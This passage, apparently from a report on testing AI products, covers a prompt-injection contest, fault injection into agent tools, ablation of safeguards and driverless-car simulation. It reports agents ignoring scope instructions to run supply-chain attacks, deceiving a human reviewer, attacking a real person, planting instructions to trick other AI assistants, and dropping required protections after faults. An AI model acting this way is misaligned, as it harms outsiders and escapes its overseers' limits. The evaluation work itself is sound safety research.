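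The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 138 tries against Claude Opus 4.5 and eight against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attempts weren't independent, though, because participants learned as they went and some scenarios were much harder than others. In 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, nobody successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5.

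The rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. Across all models, about 3% of attempts succeeded, compared with 13% of submissions.

One family of nearly identical attack texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian and colleagues also took the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% worked on each model. The researchers conclude that better model training won't be enough, and that products need to be designed to keep untrusted text away from decisions about what the agent does. The most capable models were slightly harder to attack, but with only 13 models this could easily be chance.

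These agents were simulations. The organisers wrote the tools' replies in advance or had a language model generate them, so the results don't show how well any shipping product's filters and permissions would have worked. Participants also saw the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to trigger, which real attackers rarely do. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. However, the rates average over participants of very different skill, so an expert would probably succeed more often. Singapore's pilot, a later case, sent outside testers to real applications.

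The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, sponsored the contest and helped design the scenarios. It and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received the full set of attacks. Such institutes could replay the attacks against a product before its release, but they become less effective against newer models. Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the contest, was vulnerable to 16% of the replayed attacks, compared with 45% for its predecessor. The organisers plan to repeat the contest every quarter with new scenarios and models.

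### Attacking the model instead of the system

Critics say that AI red teaming concentrates on the model and has too little to do with real harm. Majumdar and colleagues make the first point, citing Microsoft's white paper in support. They also object that companies start testing after they have built something, when it is too late to ask whether the product needed AI at all. They want red teams to question a project at every stage, from conception to retirement.

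Carnegie Mellon researchers have criticised AI red teaming for some time. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues asked whether it was a "silver bullet or security theater". *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), led by the university's Software Engineering Institute, reports a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red teaming. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, which none of the cybersecurity papers did. None of the AI papers reported scanning the system for weaknesses or exploiting its ordinary software.

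Sinha and colleagues also criticize researchers for competing to raise the success rate of *jailbreaks*, prompts that make a model break its own rules, without asking whether a web search would give the same information. Attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the AI or in the software around it. Proper controls can make a secure system out of insecure components, so a high success rate against the model alone doesn't show that the product is insecure.

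Microsoft's practice addresses part of this. Most of the products it tested were more than a model, its testers start from harm to people, and they reported a problem with an old video program alongside the failures of language models. The Carnegie Mellon review covers published papers, which may contain little about what companies do internally. But Microsoft's white paper is a company's account of its own work, and its five case studies illustrate the range of the team's findings without showing how typical they are. Testing a finished product also doesn't address Majumdar and colleagues' objection about timing.

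Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute have since tried combining red teaming with hazard analysis. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, staged a war game about a drone swarm that guards a military base under a single human operator. The defenders used STPA-Sec, a version of the hazard analysis method STPA that covers attacks as well as accidents. The attackers used a modified form of STPA-Sec and knew the system only from outside.

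The attackers came up with 21 attacks. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and ten were at least partly successful. In one successful attack, ambiguous signals drew a drone away from the real intruder. The drone was working as designed, since it investigates anything unclear. Another attack, in which intruders dressed as friendly troops, failed because the base identified its own people by machine-readable tags, a safeguard outside the vision model.

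This is close to the comparison between design documents and a running product that would show what each method misses, but the attackers had no running product. That left the result of one attack open. The attackers proposed wearing patches with patterns that make a vision model overlook a person, and the defenders considered training the model to resist them. Walsh and colleagues recorded the outcome as "practical red teaming required".

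## Injecting tool faults into working agents

Products also go wrong when nobody is attacking them. A search service goes down, a payment system answers too slowly, or a database returns last month's record. Testers could wait a long time for such a fault to occur when it would reveal a problem, so they cause one deliberately and see how the rest of the product responds. This is called *fault injection*.

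A *fault* is a defect or disturbance inside a system, and a *failure* is wrong behaviour visible at its boundary. If the hypothetical shop's refund tool times out, that is a fault. The product fails if the assistant then tells the customer that the money is on its way, but not if it says that the refund didn't go through and hands the case to a member of staff.

Engineers first injected faults into computer hardware by imitating errors in processors and memory, according to *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Later tools dropped, delayed or corrupted network traffic, or disrupted messages between the services that make up a large website. *Chaos engineering* injects faults into live systems, a practice that *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) traces to Netflix. Testing on a copy of the system is safer for agents that can move money, and the agent experiments described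 here all ran outside live products.

### Where, what kind, how long and what to measure

Most fault-injection tests of agents inject faults at the interface between the agent and its tools, where a tester can change a tool's reply without touching the agent's code. Faults can also start in the chips that run the model. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), the model stayed fluent under some hardware faults but took well-formed actions that were wrong, such as making an unjustified change to a transaction.

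The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs. Zhou and colleagues deleted messages between cooperating agents that worked on an administration website. When the researchers deleted the result of a lookup, the agents still succeeded in 35% to 76% of cases, often because they could look again. When the researchers deleted the final handover of evidence, agents that had only one route for it never succeeded.

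A tool fault can affect the timing or content of a reply. The reply may come late or never, or it may arrive on time but contain an error message, the wrong type of data or a plausible but false value.

A *permanent* fault recurs on every call until somebody repairs the cause, a *transient* fault clears by itself, and an *intermittent* fault comes and goes. Retrying makes sense after a transient fault but is useless after a permanent one, so the same agent can do well in a test of one kind and badly in a test of the other. ReliabilityBench injected faults into individual tool calls, and a simple agent recovered from 38 of 47. An agent that also reflected on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52, though the difference could be due to chance. The simple agent's pass rate fell by 7.5% when about one call in six failed.

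Gupta used a program to check the final state of the simulated system, for example whether a flight was booked in the right passenger's name. This catches an agent that falsely claims success, but it also fails an agent that honestly reports a broken tool. To tell them apart, testers also need to read what the agent told the user.

### How MCP-Injector chooses its faults

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built MCP-Injector, a fault injector for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. It sits between the agent and the tool's server, acting as the server to the agent and as the agent to the server, so neither the agent nor the tool needs any changes. It reads each call, then either passes it on or injects a fault, and it logs every fault.

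The researchers based the mix of faults on reported incidents. They collected discussions from 1,774 public GitHub repositories of MCP tool servers, where users report problems and developers propose changes, and kept 57,240 threads after filtering. GPT-4o sorted these by fault type and duration, and two researchers checked the method on a sample of 117. Most threads described no failure, but 13,824 described one with a clear type and duration. The more often a combination of type and duration appeared in these threads, the more often the injector selects it.

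| Fault type | What the injector does | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | Returns an error message instead of a result | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about a third of the words with random values | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | Never answers | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | Returns the wrong type of data, such as a number instead of text | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | Waits 30 seconds before answering | 1.5% |
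| Minor mistake | Changes single characters in about 8% of the words | 1.4% |

Permanent faults make up 91.3% of the mix, intermittent faults 8.0% and transient faults 0.75%. These shares are based on what people reported, and someone whose tool fails once and then works has little reason to file a report. Brief faults therefore probably make up a much larger share in operation than in the mix. Iannillo and colleagues call the mix a stress profile for this reason.

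The experiment used 25 tasks, each with one server that offered several tools. Two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and the larger gpt-oss-120B, ran in three agent frameworks, which were the MCP-Bench benchmark's reference agent, the OpenAI Agents SDK and LangChain. Each combination ran without the injector, with the injector passing everything through unchanged, and with the injector introducing faults. Running each task three times in every condition gave 1,350 runs. Each completed run's score was the median of five grades from GPT-4o mini. Scores in the pass-through runs differed little from those without the injector, so the injector itself did little or no harm.

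### What happened when the tools broke

The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 when faults were injected, but 420 of the 450 runs with faults finished. Among runs that finished both with and without faults, the score fell from 8.26 to 3.53, so a team that counted only crashes and time-outs would have missed most of this drop.

The fall is so large partly because the faults lasted so long. The injector picked a fault at the first tool call of a run, and a permanent fault hit every later call, whichever tool the agent tried. Of the 1,905 faults that occurred, 99.5% were permanent. The most common fault was an explicit error, which therefore left the agent with no working tool. The score of 3.23 mostly measures how well agents manage without tools, which depends on the task. Scores fell by 19% on a unit-conversion task and by 97% on one that needed live data about games. The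 much smaller fall in ReliabilityBench is a better guide to the effect of brief faults, although its tasks, models and scoring also differ.

The grading also contributed to the fall. In one run, the agent told the user that it couldn't reach the map search and offered to try another approach, but it scored zero on every measure. If the shop's refund tool were down, a similar reply might be the best a customer could get.

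Some agents scored well without using their tools. In one run, the 120B model did every unit conversion from memory and got 9.3 for task completion. Iannillo and colleagues found 27 runs with faults in which the judge rated the answer adequate but the tool use very poor. Faults weren't the main cause, because the same thing happened in 21 pass-through runs and 16 runs without the injector. In 17 of the 27 runs, the agent never called a tool, so no fault could reach it. Converting units from memory may be harmless, but an assistant that answers from memory whether an order qualifies for a refund is guessing. A tester would have to check the trace to see whether it looked up the order.

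The larger model coped no better with faults, as both models kept about the same share of their fault-free score. However, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.39 to +0.37, on a scale where 1 means no loss, so either model could have a real advantage. With faults, the 120B model finished 91.1% of runs and the smaller model finished 95.6%, but about half of that gap existed without faults, and the rest could be chance. The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is too strong for a comparison of two models from one family on one computer.

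After a fault, the MCP-Bench agent tried another tool 68% of the time, while the LangChain and OpenAI agents stopped calling tools and wrote an answer in 44% and 49% of cases. The LangChain agent lost about 4.3 points to faults, and the other two lost 0.8 to 0.9 points more. Iannillo and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, since only one of the two comparisons reached statistical significance, and only barely. The MCP-Bench agent also made more calls and so encountered more faults, 8.6 per run compared with 2.3 for LangChain and 1.8 for OpenAI. Switching tools couldn't help when every tool was broken, but it might have helped if only one had been broken.

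### Errors and plausible wrong data

An agent can at least see from an explicit error that something is wrong. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) compared such errors with faults that give no warning. Their software records an agent's run, then repeats it with one tool reply altered, reusing the recorded replies for matching calls. They tested four models, one of them in two harnesses, on 120 scenarios. In 40 of these, a tool timed out, returned an error, refused permission or changed its data format. In another 40, the data were out of date, contradictory, off-topic or empty. The other 40 were attacks.

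The agents passed 184 of 200 runs when tools returned errors, but 95 of 200 when tools returned bad data. One task asked for the current population of India, and the altered reply gave the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion. The reply included the year, but three of the five agents presented the old figure as current. The other two gave the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. The shop's old returns page would cause the same kind of error.

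Mazumder and Lia then tried several fixes on Llama 3.3, the weakest model. Automatic retries raised its score on time-outs from three out of ten to ten out of ten. On stale data, it passed only three or four scenarios out of ten whichever fix was used, because an outdated answer looks plausible and doesn't trigger error handling. Retries also fixed all ten permission errors, but this is weak evidence about real products. AgentCheck alters only one reply, so the second attempt succeeds, whereas a real tool that refuses permission will usually refuse it again.

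Small differences in these scores may be due to chance. Before any fix, Llama passed eight of the ten server-error scenarios in one set of runs and five in another. The gap between 184 and 95 is too large to be chance, but it partly depends on how hard Mazumder and Lia made each kind of scenario. They wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and advise readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis.

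Zhou and colleagues injected faults into messages between agents and measured how often the resulting failures were silent, meaning that the system carried on after the fault and only later got the task wrong. Of 8,335 failed runs with complete records, 20.7% were silent. The rate was 76.2% when part of a message was missing and 26.3% when its meaning had changed. It was zero when the final evidence never arrived or missed its deadline, because the missing message stopped the work.

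The overall figure of 76.2% depends on how many faults of each kind the researchers injected, so it doesn't estimate the rate in deployed products. It also reflects strict scoring. In one silent failure, the final answer was correct, but the run counted as failed because the message had lost the evidence for it.

A second route for the evidence prevented many failures but few silent ones. In a matched comparison, agents arranged in a single chain failed in 94.6% of runs, and agents with the extra route failed in 32.1%. Silent failures fell only from 17.6% to 16.6% of runs, so they made up about half of the failures that remained.

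### When the safety component breaks

Guardrails can break too. If the shop's output filter doesn't answer in time, the surrounding code must either send the reply unchecked (*failing open*) or hold it back (*failing closed*). Failing open keeps the assistant running during an outage, and customers may notice nothing. A monitor that reads traces for signs of trouble can also break without anyone noticing. If the software cuts a long trace short before passing it on, the monitor may correctly report no trouble in the part it received and miss a problem in the rest.

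Ordinary end-to-end tests would rarely reveal a filter that fails open. Suppose the filter times out on one reply in 500, and one reply in 200 needs blocking. If these events are independent, both happen on one reply in 100,000, and testers would need about 300,000 ordinary replies for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. With fault injection, they can make the filter hang, get the assistant to draft a reply that the filter normally blocks, and check whether that reply reaches the customer. To test the monitor, they would put the suspicious action after the point where the software cuts the trace.

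A short literature search found no published experiment on either fault, and MCP-Injector doesn't cut replies short. The closest study, *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested agents that had to take a protective step before acting, which was backing up a file before changing it, scanning a document before uploading it, or checking access before querying a database. The researchers made the protective service fail in some runs, then inspected the files, uploads and queries to see whether the protection had been in place.

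Agents acted without the required protection in 49.4% of runs when the faults targeted the protective service, and in 33.5% of runs with no faults. GPT-4.1 mini skipped the protection from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults, while DeepSeek Flash kept it in all 36. In 50 runs, the agent dropped the protection after a fault. It still completed the task in 39 of those, so a test that checked only for task completion would have passed them.

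These rates don't carry over directly to a filter that times out, because in this study a language model decided whether to continue without protection. With a filter, a programmer usually decides in advance what happens if it times out.

In a further 864 runs, Ma and colleagues compared agents that made the decision themselves with agents whose actions a separate program blocked unless the protection was in place. All 97 losses of protection occurred without the program, as expected if the block was built correctly. But when the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini completed only nine of 35 tasks with blocking alone, compared with 21 of 33 when the program also suggested a safe way to continue.

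### Choosing which faults to inject

Testers can't try every fault. With six types of fault and three durations, a shop conversation with five tool calls has 90 possible single faults. Testing them all in 300 such conversations would take 27,000 runs, before any repeats or combinations of faults, and most of these runs would probably reveal nothing new.

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues injected faults into driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. They defined a safety margin, δ = *d*safe − *d*stop, where *d*safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and *d*stop is how far it needs to stop. The car is safe while δ is positive. They used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the parts of the software affect one another, to predict the margin after a given fault, and searched for faults that would reduce a positive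 margin to zero or less.

In one example, another car cuts in on a motorway and the margin shrinks from 20 metres to 2. A fault at that moment raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 and causes a crash. On an empty road, the same fault would probably do no harm.

The researchers listed 98,400 possible faults, which would have taken 615 days to test. In under four hours, the guided search picked out 561 that it predicted would be critical, and 460 of them created a hazard. These hazards occurred in only 68 of 7,200 scenes. Over several weeks, 5,000 random injections produced no hazard. The software recalculates its commands many times a second and smooths them, so most brief errors disappear before they affect the car.

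However, this comparison exaggerates the benefit of guidance. If the 460 hazardous faults came from the list of 98,400, at least one in 214 faults on that list was hazardous, and 5,000 random draws from it should have found about 23. The random injections found none, which suggests that most of them were milder than the faults on the list. Some flipped single bits in the processor, whereas the faults on the list forced part of the software to output its minimum or maximum value. Even so, 23 hazards in several weeks would be far fewer than the 460 that the guided search found in hours.

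Agents have no simple safety measure like a car's stopping distance, but testers can still choose faults by the harm they might cause. In the study by Ma and colleagues, agents dropped a protection after a fault in 16.5% of runs with faults aimed at the protective service and in 3.6% of runs with random faults. The random faults reached the agents less often, which explains part of the difference.

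A hazard analysis can suggest which faults to inject. The unsafe actions listed in the calendar agent's analysis include sending an email that announces a move after the calendar has rejected it. To test for this, a team could make the calendar tool return an error when the agent tries to move the meeting, then check whether Bob still receives an email with the new time.

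## Comparing a system with and without one of its parts

When an agent can do something dangerous, its developers will want to know which part makes that possible. They can remove one part or swap it for another, run the same tasks again and compare the results, which is called *ablation*. Fault injection, by contrast, disturbs a part but leaves it in place. If ablation shows that most of the danger comes from one tool, the company can withhold that tool from most customers.

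### Two ways to divide a success rate

A hypothetical agent has three parts: a language model, a web browser and a code runner that executes programs the model writes. Testers have it attempt simulated break-ins on a practice network. The model succeeds in 10% of attempts on its own, 20% with the browser, 30% with the code runner, and 70% with both. Without the model, the agent does nothing, so its success rate is zero.

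The simplest measure of a part's contribution is the *leave-one-out difference*, the success rate of the full system minus its rate without that part. If *N* is the full set of parts and *v* is the success rate of any set, the difference for part *i* is

LOO(*i*) = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

The leave-one-out differences are 70 points for the model, 40 for the browser and 50 for the code runner. They add up to 160, although the whole agent succeeds only 70% of the time. Of those 70 points, 10 need only the model, 10 need the model and the browser, 20 need the model and the code runner, and 30 need all three. Removing any one part loses those last 30 points, so the differences count them three times.

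The *Shapley value*, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, divides the total without counting anything twice. Testers imagine adding the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much the success rate rises when a given part arrives:

φ(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of parts that leaves out *i*. |*S*| is the number of parts in *S*, and *n* is the number of parts in the system. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in *S* come before *i*.

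Three parts can be added in six orders. In three of them, the browser comes before the model and adds nothing. In one, it comes between the model and the third part and adds 10 points. In the other two, it comes last and adds 40. Its average contribution is (0 + 0 + 0 + 10 + 40 + 40) / 6 = 15 points.

| Part | Success rate without it | Leave-one-out difference | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0% | 70 | 35 |
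| Browser | 30% | 40 | 15 |
| Code runner | 20% | 50 | 20 |
| Total | – | 160 | 70 |

For a company deciding whether to withhold the browser, the leave-one-out difference is the relevant measure, because withholding the browser would cut the success rate by 40 points. Its Shapley value of 15 would make it look much less important than it is. Shapley values divide a fixed total among the parts, and the shares depend on what counts as a part. If the testers treat the model as always present, only 60 points remain to divide, and the browser's share rises from 15 to 25.

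Shapley values also require testing more configurations. A system with ten parts has 1,024 possible combinations, while leave-one-out differences need 11 configurations, so testers usually take a random sample of the orders in which parts can be added. With 100 runs of each configuration, the browser's 40 points have a margin of error of about 13 points at 95% confidence, and the 30 points that need all three parts have a margin of about 16.

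A developer that publishes one score with tools and one without, here 70% and 10%, has measured only two configurations. A reader would learn that the tools matter but not whether withholding one of them would be enough.

### When each safeguard seems to do nothing

Leave-one-out differences can also understate a part's contribution. Suppose a product has two filters, and harmful requests in the test succeed 0% of the time with both filters or either one alone, and 60% of the time with neither. Each filter's leave-one-out difference is zero, so a manager who relies on these differences might remove both. Each filter's Shapley value is 30 percentage points.

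Real products have this kind of overlap. OpenAI describes its protection against cyber abuse as layers of refusals trained into the model, classifiers that run around it, and offline detection of abuse. Testing one layer with the others on measures what it adds when they work, and testing it with the others off measures how well it would protect the system if they failed. Both tests matter because a single outage can disable two filters that run on the same service. Testers should therefore also remove safeguards in pairs, at least the pairs that could plausibly fail together.

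### Re-tuning what is left

These comparisons change only one part of the system, which may not be a fair test. If the testers remove the browser but the prompt still includes instructions to look things up online, the model may waste half its steps calling a tool that no longer exists. Part of the drop in performance then comes from the outdated prompt rather than the loss of the browser.

For a dangerous capability, this error makes withholding a part look more protective than it is. An attacker who can't use the browser will rewrite the prompt, spend more on computing or find a substitute. If the invented agent could get from 30% back to 50% this way, withholding the browser would lower its score by 20 points, not 40. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes its measured capability, so testers need to adjust even the budget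 on both sides of a comparison. I would trust an ablation most when the testers report results for both the frozen system and the re-tuned one, and have put about the same effort into tuning the full system.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tests OpenAI's flagship model in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue from it.

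The headline scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Each is that harness's best result, and they come from different settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Matching the settings changes the gap:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
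| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harness therefore makes a difference of 36 to 81 points, depending on the model's reasoning effort, which is not part of the harness. More reasoning mostly helped when the harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning and made almost no difference when it didn't. It is unclear why Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. The adapter also cost less, at about $17,300 compared with $26,100 at maximum effort.

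The adapter changes two things at once, and ARC Prize reports no run with only one of them, so it's unclear from these scores whether the preserved reasoning or the compaction did more. The Standard harness leaves out features that OpenAI designed for its own models, so it isn't a neutral baseline for Astra. ARC Prize keeps it because it gives every company's model the same interface. A tester who wants to know what Astra can do for customers should use the harness customers get. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous capability, testing with only the Standard harness would have badly understated it.

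Mixing the harnesses also distorts comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%. Changing the model first adds 55 of the 92 points between the scores in the press reports, and then changing the harness adds the other 37. That split depends on the order of the changes, as in the invented example. Dividing the credit properly would require a fourth score, for Sol with the adapter.

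### Novices with and without language models

The system under test can also include a person. Concern about AI and biology often rests on benchmarks in which models answer technical questions better than experts do. These benchmarks test only one component, the model, so they don't show whether a beginner gets further in a laboratory with it than without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model a dual-use procedure. Because one person can't learn the same skill twice, the researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the samples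 didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people with language models (5.2%) and five with internet access but no models (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. Nine successes are too few to show whether the models helped or hurt, because the result is compatible with the models cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

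The results based on more successes suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% of people succeeded with language models and 55.3% without, and the model group finished about six days sooner. People with models also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is the paper's best single estimate, though the researchers chose the analysis only because completion rates had turned out so low.

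People adapt when a tool is missing. The internet group searched the web more than the model group did, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The trial therefore measured what models add for someone who has had eight weeks to find alternatives, which is closer to the real question than a test in which people couldn't adapt. The model group may not have got the most out of its models. All the participants had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers split them into groups, but 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. Four people in the internet group also admitted to occasional use of AI for study, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

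The trial used mid-2025 models, which newer ones have long since surpassed, and ran them without safety classifiers. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. They also split the procedure into separate tasks and supplied the materials, so nobody had to carry one piece of work through from beginning to end, and even this trial did not test the whole.

### Tests with the classifiers off

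*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's tests of the model before its public release. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the target relies on. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent is stuck on a hard security exercise and seems to have internet access by accident. They tested whether the agent would attack outside developers who had nothing to do with the exercise. Other language models simulated every tool's replies, so nothing reached a real system.

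Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block this kind of activity, were off in every run. Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of it, but they report no runs with the classifiers on.

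Their result is therefore the "without" half of an ablation. Adding the classifiers could lower the rate by nearly 29 points or by almost nothing, and the test can't show which. The 29.2% figure also isn't a forecast for the product customers use. The scenarios were designed to bring out the behaviour, which raises the rate, while some runs hit their limit before the agent had finished, which lowers it.

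Switching the classifiers off was still sensible. If they had been on and blocked everything, all three models might have scored zero, which would have hidden the differences in how the models themselves behave, just as each redundant filter hides the other's effect. The test shows that training alone didn't reliably keep Astra within its limits, and that Astra did worse on this measure than its predecessors. The products may rank differently. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026, so Astra's classifiers may make up some or all of the difference.

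It would be fairly easy to complete the comparison by running the same scenarios with the classifiers on and noting the stage at which each attack stopped. Astra's attacks typically began with research on a developer and went on to writing the malicious code, creating a fake identity, winning over a human reviewer and delivering the code. A classifier that acts only at the last stage would prevent the worst harm, but only after a reviewer had been deceived. Even if the tests found no failures, they wouldn't establish that the system is reliable in other settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes the same limit in its alignment tests.

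Souly and colleagues ran one complete comparison, testing Astra with and without a single sentence in its instructions. They used the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing. With the original instructions, which listed the permitted parts of the network, Astra reached the final stage of an attack in 26 of 50 runs (52%). With an added sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in four of 49 (8%). That is still too often to rely on the sentence as a safeguard.

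Adding information to a system can change its behaviour much less than adding an instruction. In July 2026, during another AISI exercise, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the record of that run, edited the summary that the agent carried forward, and let it continue with simulated tools. When they added up to 16 pieces of evidence that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed, even though it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. They left Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to mean much.

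The classifiers were also off in AISI's test of a hardened practice network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Several other defences were missing. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no human or AI team responded to alarms, AISI had to turn off a Windows protection, and a router error gave the models more access than intended. Nobody knows how far the success rate would fall if AISI restored any one of these defences. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, which would isolate the effect of that initial access.

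Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which Astra found a flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code. The browser's content sandbox, a barrier that confines such code, was switched off for the test. Irregular states that the flaw alone wouldn't fully compromise a browser in its ordinary configuration.

### Safe models in unsafe combinations

The part removed may also belong to another company. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that an adversary can split a harmful task into pieces and give each piece to the model best suited to it. A capable model that refuses harmful requests handles the difficult pieces that look harmless, and a weaker model that doesn't refuse them handles the easy pieces that look harmful. These combinations produced hacking scripts, vulnerable code, explicit images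 and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model did alone.

Unlike the redundant filters, which each seem worthless when testers remove them one at a time, these parts each seem harmless when tested separately. A classifier that judges one request at a time would probably let the harmless-looking pieces through, since nothing in them is forbidden. The capable model's developer would have to test that model together with a weaker one that anyone can download, then subtract what the weaker model can do alone.

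Jones and colleagues asked red teams to look beyond single models. The 2026 tests of Astra still scored one model at a time, so they don't cover an attacker who has a second model. Agents can also bring in other models on their own initiative. During the July incident, Mythos 5 planted instructions meant to trick other people's AI coding assistants into helping it.

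## Waymo's driving software in closed-loop simulation

Testing of integrated AI products as a whole is most developed for driverless cars. A robotaxi combines machine-learning models with sensors, maps, ordinary code and remote staff, and its mistakes can kill people, so its makers need strong evidence before they let it drive alone. They also have advantages that chatbot makers lack. Cars obey known physics, a company can choose the roads and weather its cars drive in, and police and insurers have counted human drivers' crashes for decades. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has described its methods in a series of papers.

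### Why test drives are not enough

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are no more dangerous than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If *R* is the chance of getting through one mile without a death, the chance of *n* such miles in a row is *R*ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the distance needed for 95% confidence:

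*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*R*), with *R* = 1 − 0.0000000109

By the 3/*n* rule, applied here to miles instead of conversations, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Even a fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have a 45% chance of at least one death along the way, and then 275 million miles would no longer be enough. Measuring a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

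*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND and others for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, whose formula doesn't use the normal distribution. The 8.8-billion-mile figure does use it, but is based on about 96 deaths, enough for the approximation to work.

A better objection is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. In a post called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher on a system-safety mailing list argues that the useful question is how much the driving adds to a developer's existing confidence. Simulation is one of the main sources of that confidence.

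Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly RAND's distance. But it drove most of them carrying passengers, after deciding that the cars were safe enough. The software also changed many times, whereas RAND's formula assumes one unchanging system. A new release needs evidence within weeks, and only simulation can produce that much driving so quickly.

### Replaying a drive and simulating one

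Driving software traditionally works in four stages. *Perception* turns readings from cameras, radar and lasers into a list of objects. *Prediction* estimates where each object will go. *Planning* chooses a path and a speed, and *control* turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

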